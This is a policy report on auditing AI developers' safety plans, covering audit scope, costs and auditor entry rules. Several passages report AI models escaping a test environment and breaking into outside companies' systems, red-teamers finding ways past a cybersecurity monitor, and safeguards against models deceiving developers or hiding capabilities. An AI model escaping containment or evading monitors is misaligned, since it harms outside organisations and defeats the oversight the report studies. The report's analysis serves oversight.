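Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

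Suppose Anthropic had continued developing a model without adequate safeguards in January and again in March, with a rival close behind both times. An auditor would have reported a deviation in January but not in March, because Anthropic had by then changed its policy to allow this when it lacks a significant lead. The auditor could check that Anthropic approved and published the new text before relying on it, but could not object to the text itself. The new condition is also difficult to audit, because whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on models that its rivals have not released.

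The rewrite is only weak evidence for Schwab's argument. California's SB 53 had made safety plans binding the month before, so legal risk may have contributed to the change. But no law required Anthropic to have an audit, and Semafor attributed the rewrite to the company's wish to avoid slowing down. A plan that describes what a company will really do also has some merit, since a pledge it would abandon under pressure misleads people who rely on it.

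#### Lists of untestable commitments

An auditor could publish a list of the commitments that were too vague to test. The House bill provides for auditors to recommend improvements to a developer's policies for ensuring compliance, and the list could be included with those recommendations. If a plan contained 80 commitments and the auditor could test only 30, readers would learn that a clean opinion covered fewer than half of them. The next year's list would show whether the developer had tightened its wording.

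This would help with vague plans but not with clear, weak ones, because an auditor can easily test a promise even when its threshold is far too high.

### Ambiguous wording: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, calls this a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

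The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

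OpenAI denied breaking the law. In the system card, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepts that it could seem to require the safeguards whenever the company uses a High cybersecurity model internally. The company says it meant them to apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

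An auditor could have settled some of the facts quickly. According to the system card, OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time, and this monitoring would not be enough for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. The main disagreement was therefore about whether the framework required more.

Records could help answer that question too. The auditor could check the drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the clause for any mention of long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. If staff first adopted the narrower reading in the week of the release, the auditor should report that.

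It would be harder to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it lacks robust evaluations and thresholds for this capability and had to rely on proxies. In an update on its framework, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", which means it is still developing threat models and advanced evaluations for it. On OpenAI's reading, a binding safeguard therefore depends on a capability it cannot yet measure well.

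The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy. A compliance auditor could ask whether the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that agreed with OpenAI's judgement, had considered the result, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the panel was right.

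OpenAI says it will make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. If the same thing happened again under such a version, an auditor would have no deviation to report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

### Missing records

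An auditor can check only the systems it knows about. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers rarely run a single model. A developer may also have research models, early versions for business partners, models adapted for one customer and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor given complete records for the main product could issue a correct opinion on it and never hear of a riskier system used by staff.

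An audit that examines only part of a company can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They also warn that auditors can easily end up checking what is best documented instead of what is most dangerous.

An auditor can look for missing systems by comparing the developer's total use of computing power with the amount used by its listed projects. If the projects account for only 85 percent, the auditor can ask about the rest. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult, and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take most claims about computing power on trust. Those auditors may find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

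Under the House bill, a compliance auditor would have a right to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could make the auditor read material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor would have to describe the information reviewed in its report, but the bill expressly requires disclosure of what the developer withheld only for adequacy assessments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like those in other fields, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason.

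### Poor tests

Staff can run every test that the plan requires and still learn too little about the model. OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in its cybersecurity evaluations. Its simulated network lacks the defences of a well-protected target, which could make a model look more dangerous than it is. Another test covers only web applications, so it could miss a model's skill at attacking other software.

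Even a good test does not settle whether the company should release the model. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking an automated monitor that screens cybersecurity requests. In one exercise, they submitted 21 methods to get past it. Six worked on all the sample requests and 14 on most. In another, experts confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The testers used earlier models, so the results might have differed slightly for the new one.

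OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the methods found in the first exercise, because it had other safeguards, and said it would fix the problems. If the plan had promised outside testing and a review of the results, a compliance auditor would mark both promises as kept.

An adequacy assessor would have to judge whether the decision was reasonable. OpenAI could argue that the testers needed well over a thousand hours to find their six complete methods, and that a user who found one would still face monitoring and a possible ban. But the UK government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a method of its own, although it did not succeed every time.

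### What an audit might have found before the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported safety experts' reactions in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

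The table shows which kinds of possible failure a records-based audit could have found if it had taken place in time. An investigation would have to establish which of them occurred at each company.

| Possible failure | What records could show | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had not put a required safeguard in place | No approval, no working system or a late start date | Whether the safeguard would have prevented the incident |
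| Staff set up a test environment incorrectly | Settings that differ from the written specification | Errors in the specification itself |
| The environment had a flaw that nobody knew about | Whether staff had tested the isolation, and when | The flaw |
| Staff noticed the problem late | The gap between the first suspicious log entry and the first response | Activity that the logs did not capture |
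| The developer underestimated the model | Which results managers saw before they approved its use | What the model could really do |

Anthropic's incidents look easier to catch, because an incorrect setting can remain in a configuration file for weeks and an auditor can compare it with what staff were supposed to do. But the auditor would have a reason to look only if the plan, or a control written to carry it out, covers the setup of evaluations and not just public releases.

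At OpenAI, an auditor could have checked the safeguards for internal use. The company already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models in the incident reportedly worked independently for days. In February, OpenAI had cited a lack of long-range autonomy in its defence, and Nolan quotes Johnston's argument that it could no longer rely on this. An auditor in June could have asked when OpenAI had last reassessed long-range autonomy and what it had done as a result. An audit could not have revealed the previously unknown flaw that the models exploited, because no record of it existed.

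The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI's framework required a halt. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to have reached that level. But the definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the flaws in this incident might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point.

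In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company presented this as separate from the incident. A compliance auditor could find out when OpenAI classified a model as Critical and whether development stopped on that date. The auditor would need to judge the model independently to say that OpenAI should have acted earlier.

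Any of these findings would also depend on timing, because an audit of 2025 would have been too early and the report from an audit of 2026 would probably have come after the damage.

### More access and more tests: the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which adds to the access and work of the one below.

| Level | Usual length | Access | Work | What it can still miss |
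|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; a small amount of internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities; brief attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; test logs, decision records and past incidents; staff from several teams | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests; check that the audited model is the one in use; review how staff make decisions | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
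| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Monitor systems continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, physical facilities and hardware | Verify hardware; make unannounced inspections; use several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be reached by mid-year with some investment, but that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

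A compliance audit without model tests does not exactly match any of these levels, because even AAL-1 includes model tests. The main purpose of a compliance audit is to find gaps between what a company writes down and what its staff do, and AAL-1 can miss those gaps. The organisational work at AAL-2 is much closer to a compliance audit, since auditors read release checklists and decision records and interview staff from different teams.

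In the paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditors say that they reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. Checking the release procedure is a compliance audit, and another auditor could do it in much the same way at a different developer. To reproduce the evaluations, the auditors need people who understand the tests, access to the right version of the model and enough computing power to run it. They may also need new tests for the next model.

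This extra work directly addresses poor tests and makes missing records easier to notice. It also makes audits more expensive and harder to compare. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while audits at the top two levels cost several million a year. And if two auditors design different tests, good results from each may not mean the same thing.

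An AAL-2 audit might not address weaknesses in the plan itself. Auditors could repeat a test and confirm the score, but they would have to accept the developer's threshold unless the terms of the engagement also allowed them to judge whether it was safe.

### Judging the plan: the FRONTIER Act's second tier

The FRONTIER Act would require that judgement for the largest developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 17 September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

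The licensed auditor, or IVO, would have to consider risks from both the models the developer releases and those it uses only internally.

The bill of the U.S. House of Representatives sets out a fairly quick process:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least once every six months. The report lists any failures and recommends corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them.
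3. The IVO then has seven days to say whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Because the IVO sends its report directly to the government, the developer cannot delay or soften it. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious safety incident. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

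These powers would have been useful in July 2026, when a yearly audit might have been months away. But the central judgement, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, would be hard to standardise. Suppose one IVO puts the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The expected losses are then $10 million and $1 billion. If both expect the model to bring $500 million of benefits, the first will find the risk acceptable and the second will not.

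Nobody has good data on such probabilities, so disagreements of this size are quite possible. Each IVO would also propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, within minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. Schwab considers adequacy the most important thing to assess but the hardest, because there is no authoritative standard for it. She wants the law to require adequacy assessments before the standards are ready, to give regulators a reason to write them.

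These reports would add to a very large developer's audit costs. Smaller developers covered by the bill would not need them, so the main safeguard against weak plans at those developers would be the minimum contents set by regulation.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised a different kind of outside check. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

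An evaluator who works inside a company could hear about a risky internal model while staff are still deciding whether to use it, whereas a yearly auditor might learn of it months later, or never. Embedding an evaluator resembles AAL-3, where auditors review decisions as they happen, but only if the company gives the evaluator similar access. An embedded evaluator who cannot attend the important meetings or publish an unfavourable opinion might add very little.

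The arrangement would need skilled people all year. Their findings would depend on the questions they thought to ask and on which staff confided in them, so developers would be hard to compare. They could also grow close to the people they work beside. A yearly auditor with a fixed list of controls would see much less of the company, but could apply the same checks at the next developer for a more predictable fee.

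## What an audit costs

A yearly compliance audit of a large AI developer would probably cost between half a million and a few million dollars in fees. The developer might spend about as much again on its own staff, lawyers and secure facilities. These are estimates from assumed hours and rates, because nobody has published the price of a completed one. The best check on them is the US experience with audits of companies' financial controls, which at first cost far more than the government had predicted.

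### Where the money goes

The fee for an audit usually depends mainly on the auditors' hours and hourly rates. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review takes longer when the relevant information is scattered across several teams. The developer has its own costs, since senior managers negotiate the terms, employees attend interviews, and lawyers decide which documents the auditor may see.

Some of this work is much the same for any developer. The table gives a rough division.

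| Cost | Mostly fixed | Grows with the developer or the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Agreeing the scope, reading the plan, building the list of controls, writing the report | Models, releases and logged events to check |
| Developer's staff time | A contact person for the auditor; managers' time on the terms and findings | Interviews and searches for records |
| Secure access | Vetting the auditors, setting up a reading room, logging the files they open | Amount of sensitive material |
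| Legal review | The contract and confidentiality terms | Documents to read before disclosure, disputed findings, redactions |
| Work for several jurisdictions | Learning what each law requires | Separate reports and extra checks |

Suppose a developer with four models pays a $1.28 million fee, of which 40 percent is fixed and the rest is proportional to the number of models. A developer with one model would then pay $704,000, or 55 percent as much. Homewood and colleagues warn that, for this reason, reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies.

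Legal review could take up a large share of the developer's own costs. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and that its findings could be used as evidence in court. It advises developers to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. Cooley sells this kind of advice, but the concern is reasonable. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, could be close to the price of the audit, so a developer has good reason to pay lawyers to read the draft report closely.

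Cooley also recommends that developers start preparing well before the first audit, because setting up the necessary governance and record-keeping can take a long time. Only the extra records and preparation that an outside auditor needs should count as a cost of the audit, since a developer has to follow its plan whether or not anyone checks.

Governments may also charge developers fees, separate from the auditor's. The U.S. House bill would make large developers pay for the federal register on which they must file a yearly disclosure statement, and Cooley reports that Illinois developers must pay assessments towards the cost of running the state's scheme.

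### A worked estimate

Assume that eight people work on the audit for ten 40-hour weeks, and that the auditor charges $400 for each hour. The fee is then

8 × 10 × 40 × $400 = $1.28 million.

For a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, the audit would cost about 0.26 percent of revenue. The House bill's lower threshold is $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, or about $16.7 million and $333 million a year. For a developer at that threshold, the audit would cost about 7.7 percent of yearly revenue but only 0.4 percent of yearly development spending.

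The audit's cost as a share of development spending is a better guide to whether such a company can afford it than its cost as a share of revenue. Investors already pay for about $20 of development for every dollar the company earns, so an extra $1.28 million is unlikely to decide whether it survives. The share of revenue would matter more if investors stopped paying.

#### Are the hours realistic?

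Lawmakers have had little information about what audits would cost. In its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes seven other California bills that included an AI audit requirement at some stage, but it doesn't estimate the cost of an audit under any of them. The committee quotes a letter in which business groups opposing one bill call the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and say it lacks the resources for complex audits. The groups had a reason to stress the difficulties, but a shortage of qualified people would raise hourly rates.

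*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes in other industries, then estimated how many people each part of an AI audit would need and for how long. Its "governance audit" covers documents such as a developer's risk assessments, emergency procedures and rules for approving decisions. In a future where governments treat AI risks as critical, collecting and judging this evidence and managing the project would take an estimated 5 to 38 person-weeks in total. At the assumed rate of $16,000 per person-week, that would cost between $80,000 and $608,000.

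The worked estimate allows 80 person-weeks, about twice the top of that range. Some of the difference is justified, because Stein and colleagues estimated the work for a single model or major update, and mostly for documents. A yearly audit may cover several models, and the auditor has to check whether staff followed the rules throughout the year. The auditor may also need security specialists to check promises about protecting model weights. Stein and colleagues separately estimate that a cybersecurity audit takes 3.5 to 9 months of one person's work, or about $220,000 to $580,000 at the same rate. But their figures are rough approximations from early 2024, and 80 person-weeks may be too many for a developer with one model and well-kept records.

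#### Is the rate realistic?

Stein and colleagues list average salaries from the job site Glassdoor of about $95,000 for a financial accountant and $182,000 for a deep learning engineer. These come to about $46 and $88 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. A rate of $400 an hour therefore leaves plenty of room for overheads, insurance, unbilled time, senior staff and profit.

The rate could still rise because auditors need some staff who understand how AI developers test their models, and the developers want to hire the same people. Fees could also rise if only a few firms bid for the work. Using accountants to check approvals and dates, and one or two engineers to examine the test records, would cost less than using a team of engineers.

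#### What would make it expensive

The table shows the fee at different hours and rates. The hours range from the top of Stein and colleagues' range for a governance audit to three times the worked estimate.

| Auditor hours | $250 an hour | $400 an hour | $800 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,520 | $380,000 | $608,000 | $1.22 million |
| 3,200 | $800,000 | $1.28 million | $2.56 million |
| 9,600 | $2.4 million | $3.84 million | $7.68 million |

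The highest fee, $7.68 million, would be about 1.5 percent of revenue for the developer at the Illinois threshold. For the developer at the House bill's lower threshold, it would be 46 percent of yearly revenue and 2.3 percent of development spending.

The amount of sampling could easily push an audit into the bottom row. Suppose a plan produces 100 controls that each operate hundreds of times a year, and checking one item takes half an hour. If the auditor checks 59 items per control, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent are faulty, the work takes 2,950 hours. That is nearly the whole budget in the worked estimate. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would require 299 items per control and 14,950 hours, at a cost of almost $6 million.

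Many controls operate only a few times a year, so a real audit would need much less sampling than this example. But the example shows why, if a law requires an audit without setting an assurance level, two auditors could quote fees that differ by millions of dollars for what the law treats as the same job.

#### The price of testing models

Simple tests are cheap, but bespoke evaluations can cost much more. Stein and colleagues estimated that one to three people could run a set of standard benchmarks in a week, for at most $48,000 at an assumed rate of $400 an hour. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend a long time looking for dangerous abilities, would need 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month if governments treated the risks as critical. At the same rate, that would cost $640,000 to $6.4 million for one model. They gave the same range for several other kinds of test, including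 whether a model can copy itself or deceive people.

Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one safeguard, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor. That is more time than in the worked estimate for a whole compliance audit. At $400 an hour, their time would have cost $1.41 million.

A compliance auditor can read the results of such tests in a few days. If the developer's plan promises the tests, the developer has to pay for them with or without an audit.

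### The closest precedent: section 404

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every US public company to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. One such control is a rule that the person who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to the managers' assessment, though many smaller and newer companies are now exempt.

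This work is similar to a safety plan audit, because the auditor tests a company's own controls, largely from records and samples.

#### The forecast and the first bills

In June 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, estimated that companies would spend an average of about $91,000 a year on the managers' assessment, not including the auditor's fee.

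In March 2005, Financial Executives International published a survey of 217 companies that had been through the first year. They had spent an average of $4.36 million each, including about $1.3 million on the auditor's attestation. Even without that fee, their costs were more than 30 times the SEC's figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the companies had average revenue of $5 billion, much more than a typical public company. Their average cost was less than 0.1 percent of that revenue.

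Smaller companies had more difficulty handling the work. In an earlier study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, some reported paying outside consultants as much as $1.4 million, while others paid only $3,000. Fox News reported that staff accountants at smaller companies spent up to 90 percent of their time on compliance.

#### Why the forecast missed

The SEC made its estimate before anyone had defined the auditor's job. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress had created to oversee auditors, adopted its first standard for these audits, AS 2, in 2004. The standard was long and detailed. Auditors themselves had to trace each major type of transaction through the company's systems, and give one opinion on the controls and another on the managers' assessment of them.

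Managers had no detailed guidance of their own at the time, so many of them prepared for whatever they thought the auditor would want to see. Many companies also had to document controls for the first time, which was expensive but mostly a one-time expense.

Auditors also had little reason to save time. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had recently collapsed after the Enron scandal, and PCAOB inspectors were about to start reviewing the remaining firms' work. An auditor risked its reputation if it tested too little, and the client paid for any extra tests.

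The first AI audits will take place in similar conditions. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but no detailed standard exists for auditing a safety plan, so a cautious auditor may test far more than necessary. If the worked estimate were ten times too low, the fee would be $12.8 million, or 2.6 percent of revenue at the Illinois threshold and 3.8 percent of development spending at the House bill's lower threshold. Large developers could afford that, though the audit would no longer be cheap.

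There is also reason to expect a smaller overrun, because a safety plan covers a small number of models and a few dozen important decisions, whereas Section 404 covers every process that could seriously distort a company's accounts, from sales to payroll, often in several countries. Most of the developers that Illinois covers will also have had a published plan for some time.

#### The 2007 reform

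In 2007 the PCAOB replaced AS 2 with a shorter standard, AS 5. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that the board wanted to remove unnecessary procedures and align the standard with new SEC guidance for managers. AS 5 directed auditors to concentrate on the greatest risks. It dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment and gave auditors more freedom to rely on the company's own testing and on what they had learned in earlier years.

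The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, assured Congress that the changes would lower costs for small companies (Accounting Today). In 2009 the SEC published a survey of companies subject to the auditor's attestation. Their average total cost of complying with section 404 had fallen 19 percent, from $2.87 million before the reform to $2.33 million after it. Two years later, SEC staff again found that costs had declined. They advised against exempting medium-size companies because they thought the benefits to investors outweighed the cost (Claims Journal, 2011).

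The new standard probably caused only part of the decline. Costs would have fallen somewhat under the old standard too, because by 2007 most of these companies had finished documenting their controls, and their staff and auditors had several years of practice.

#### Costs by company size today

GAO's 2025 study looked at audit fees from 2019 to 2023 for 96 companies, a sample too small to represent all US public companies. Companies subject to the attestation had costs about 19 percent higher than exempt ones. In the year a company lost its exemption, its audit fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. Fees generally levelled off the year after.

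The increase may understate what the change costs a company. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* points out that fees start to rise before the exemption ends, as companies improve their controls in preparation. GAO's figure also leaves out what the company spends on its own staff and software.

At $400 an hour, $219,000 would buy about 550 hours, while the worked estimate for an AI audit allows 3,200. One reason for the gap is that a financial auditor already knows the company. It tests the controls while auditing the accounts, which it would do anyway, and it has followed much the same standard since 2007. The first auditor of a safety plan would have to learn how the developer works and build a list of controls from scratch.

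GAO also reviewed a 2013 survey in which auditors' fees made up almost half of the total cost of complying with section 404 for companies that needed the attestation. If the same were true of AI audits, a $1.28 million fee would mean a total cost of just over $2.5 million. That would be about 0.5 percent of revenue at the Illinois threshold and about 15 percent at the House bill's lower threshold. The ratio may not hold for AI audits, since a developer with poor records could spend much more on preparation than on the auditor.

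Smaller companies pay less in total for audits but more in proportion to their assets. Fixed costs are part of the reason, but GAO also describes research finding that large companies could afford better control systems, which reduced the testing their auditors had to do. For the same reason, a young AI developer that tracks its approvals in chat messages could need more testing, and so pay for more auditor hours per model than a larger rival.

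#### Who should be exempt?

US lawmakers responded to these burdens with exemptions. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares do not need the auditor's attestation under section 404(b). Most newly listed companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion are exempt for up to five years. Many developers large enough to need an Illinois audit would therefore be exempt from section 404(b) if they had just gone public.

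In 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with less than $100 million of yearly revenue, even if their shares were worth several hundred million dollars. It was thinking of businesses such as biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything. A young AI developer may have similar finances, but the House bill would require it to be audited once it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned even modest revenue. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent disasters, because a model can be dangerous before it earns much money.

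The SEC has since proposed further exemptions, which it estimates would cover about 60 percent of the companies that still need the attestation, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026). The Center, which represents audit firms that would lose fees, thinks the exemptions may be too broad. GAO's data give this concern some support. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. The exempt companies were also smaller, so the missing audit may not explain the difference.

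An audit may also reduce innovation at the company being audited. In testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2025), researchers presented evidence that section 404(b) may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young firms, and that this effect may not depend on a firm's size. If that applies to AI developers, the lost innovation could be worth more than the auditor's fee. Some of the loss might be in safety work, because the staff who run safety tests are also the people an auditor most needs to interview.

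### What could lower the cost

#### Standard lists of controls

With a shared list of controls, auditors would not each have to write their own. Suppose turning a plan into controls takes 600 of the 3,200 hours, and a standard list would cut that to 200. The saving would be $160,000, or 12.5 percent of the fee. Developers would also know from the list what records to keep, which could save them more than it saved the auditor. Costs under section 404 fell after managers and auditors received matching guidance.

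A standard list of controls would work best for tasks that most plans include, such as approving a release, protecting model weights and responding to incidents. Because developers promise different things, an auditor would still have to write controls for each developer's own thresholds and safeguards.

A developer's second audit should cost less than its first, since the auditor can start from last year's list. But if the developer changes its plan as often as Anthropic did in 2026, the saving will be smaller, because the auditor has to check the controls against each version.

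#### One report for several jurisdictions

Illinois and the House bill require almost the same audit report. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, how it deviated and how well its internal controls work. It must also list the people involved, describe the auditor's method and procedures for conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. The House bill would block the Illinois requirement, so a developer might never need both reports, but the similarity shows that one investigation could serve several laws.

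If two jurisdictions each required an audit of the same plan, two separate audits would cost $2.56 million under the worked estimate. If one auditor could do both, with 20 percent more hours for the second law's extra requirements, the total would be about $1.54 million.

Whether developers can save this money depends on lawmakers. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own schemes. It warned that developers might have to meet conflicting best practices. In July 2026 the California committee proposed an amendment that would let audits prepared for substantially similar requirements count under SB 813. Such a clause would be more valuable in laws that require audits than in a voluntary scheme.

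#### Better preparation

Homewood and colleagues suggest ways developers can reduce the auditor's hours. A developer can appoint one person to deal with the auditor, hold a meeting at the start to explain the process, and involve its lawyers early so that confidentiality questions do not delay the work. It can also review its own compliance before the audit and fix any problems it finds.

An internal review also costs money, but the developer's staff already know where the records are. They should not change old records. If they find that someone approved a March release late, they should still tell the auditor in December and explain what the company did to prevent it from happening again.

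#### AI tools for reading documents

Much of an audit consists of comparing names, dates and version numbers across thousands of records, and AI tools may be able to do some of this quickly. As an illustration, if reading documents took 30 percent of the 3,200 hours and a tool halved that time, the auditor would save 480 hours, or $192,000. Too few audits of safety plans have taken place to measure the actual saving yet.

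The auditor would also need to check the tool's work, for example by having a person read a random sample of the records. The best tools may run on models made by the developer under audit, so the auditor would be relying on a company's own product to find its mistakes. If the auditor used a rival's model instead, the developer would want proof that its confidential records could not reach the rival. An auditor could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on computers inside the developer's offices, but paying someone to set up and test the system would use up part of the saving.

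## Who may audit, and how entry rules affect the fee

A developer will usually pay less for an audit if several qualified auditors want the work. Entry rules affect how many can bid, because each condition a law sets for auditors excludes some candidates or adds to their costs. The laws and bills of 2026 contain five kinds of entry rule, from a competence test that no agency administers to a federal licence.

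### The entry rules

| Rule | Where it applies | Does an auditor need official approval? | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence test | Illinois SB 315; the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit | No | None |
| Register | California AB 1405 | Yes, from 2029, but the agency does not test skill | None |
| Voluntary designation | California SB 813 | No, but an auditor can apply | None |
| Capped pilot | Connecticut HB 5222 | Yes, to take part in the pilot | Five |
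| Federal licence | The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments | Yes | None |

The order is only approximate. California's register will be compulsory but easy to join, while its optional designation scheme has stricter requirements for auditors.

#### A competence test without approval

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, this includes experience employing or contracting with the right experts. The U.S. House bill has the same test for its yearly compliance audit, and describes the experts as people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois test more strictly, as competence in frontier model safety itself. The difference matters to an accounting firm, which could qualify under Latham's reading by bringing in a few engineers.

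No agency checks an auditor's competence in advance, so the developer has to judge it, and the auditor has no approval that could be revoked. If the federal Attorney General later decided that an auditor was unqualified, any penalty under the House bill would fall on the developer. A cautious developer might therefore hire a famous firm even if a smaller one would do the job better for less. Newcomers may therefore get few clients, even though the rule excludes almost nobody.

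#### California's register

AB 1405 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public register. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in the state without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor has to supply:

- its name, contact details and any certifications;
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits;
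- a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable.

Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. The auditor must assign a team whose members together have the necessary skills, but the agency does not have to check this before registering the firm. The agency can remove a firm that breaks the rules, but must first give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

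An auditor who checks only compliance with the Illinois law would not need to register in California, because the California rule covers audits of compliance with California law. If the auditor's report also covered California's SB 53, the rule would apply. Registration may be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover all of that, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year if 100 registered, or $250,000 to $500,000 if only 20 did. The final law lets the agency charge less than its costs, and well over 20 auditors may register because the register covers auditors of all kinds of AI systems.

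A register could also increase competition by making auditors easier to find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that businesses would become more aware of their options.

#### Voluntary designation

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to the same California agency for designation as an IVO. The application must describe the auditor's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and include documents that let the agency check these claims. The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, directs the agency to consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Companies, universities and nonprofits can all apply.

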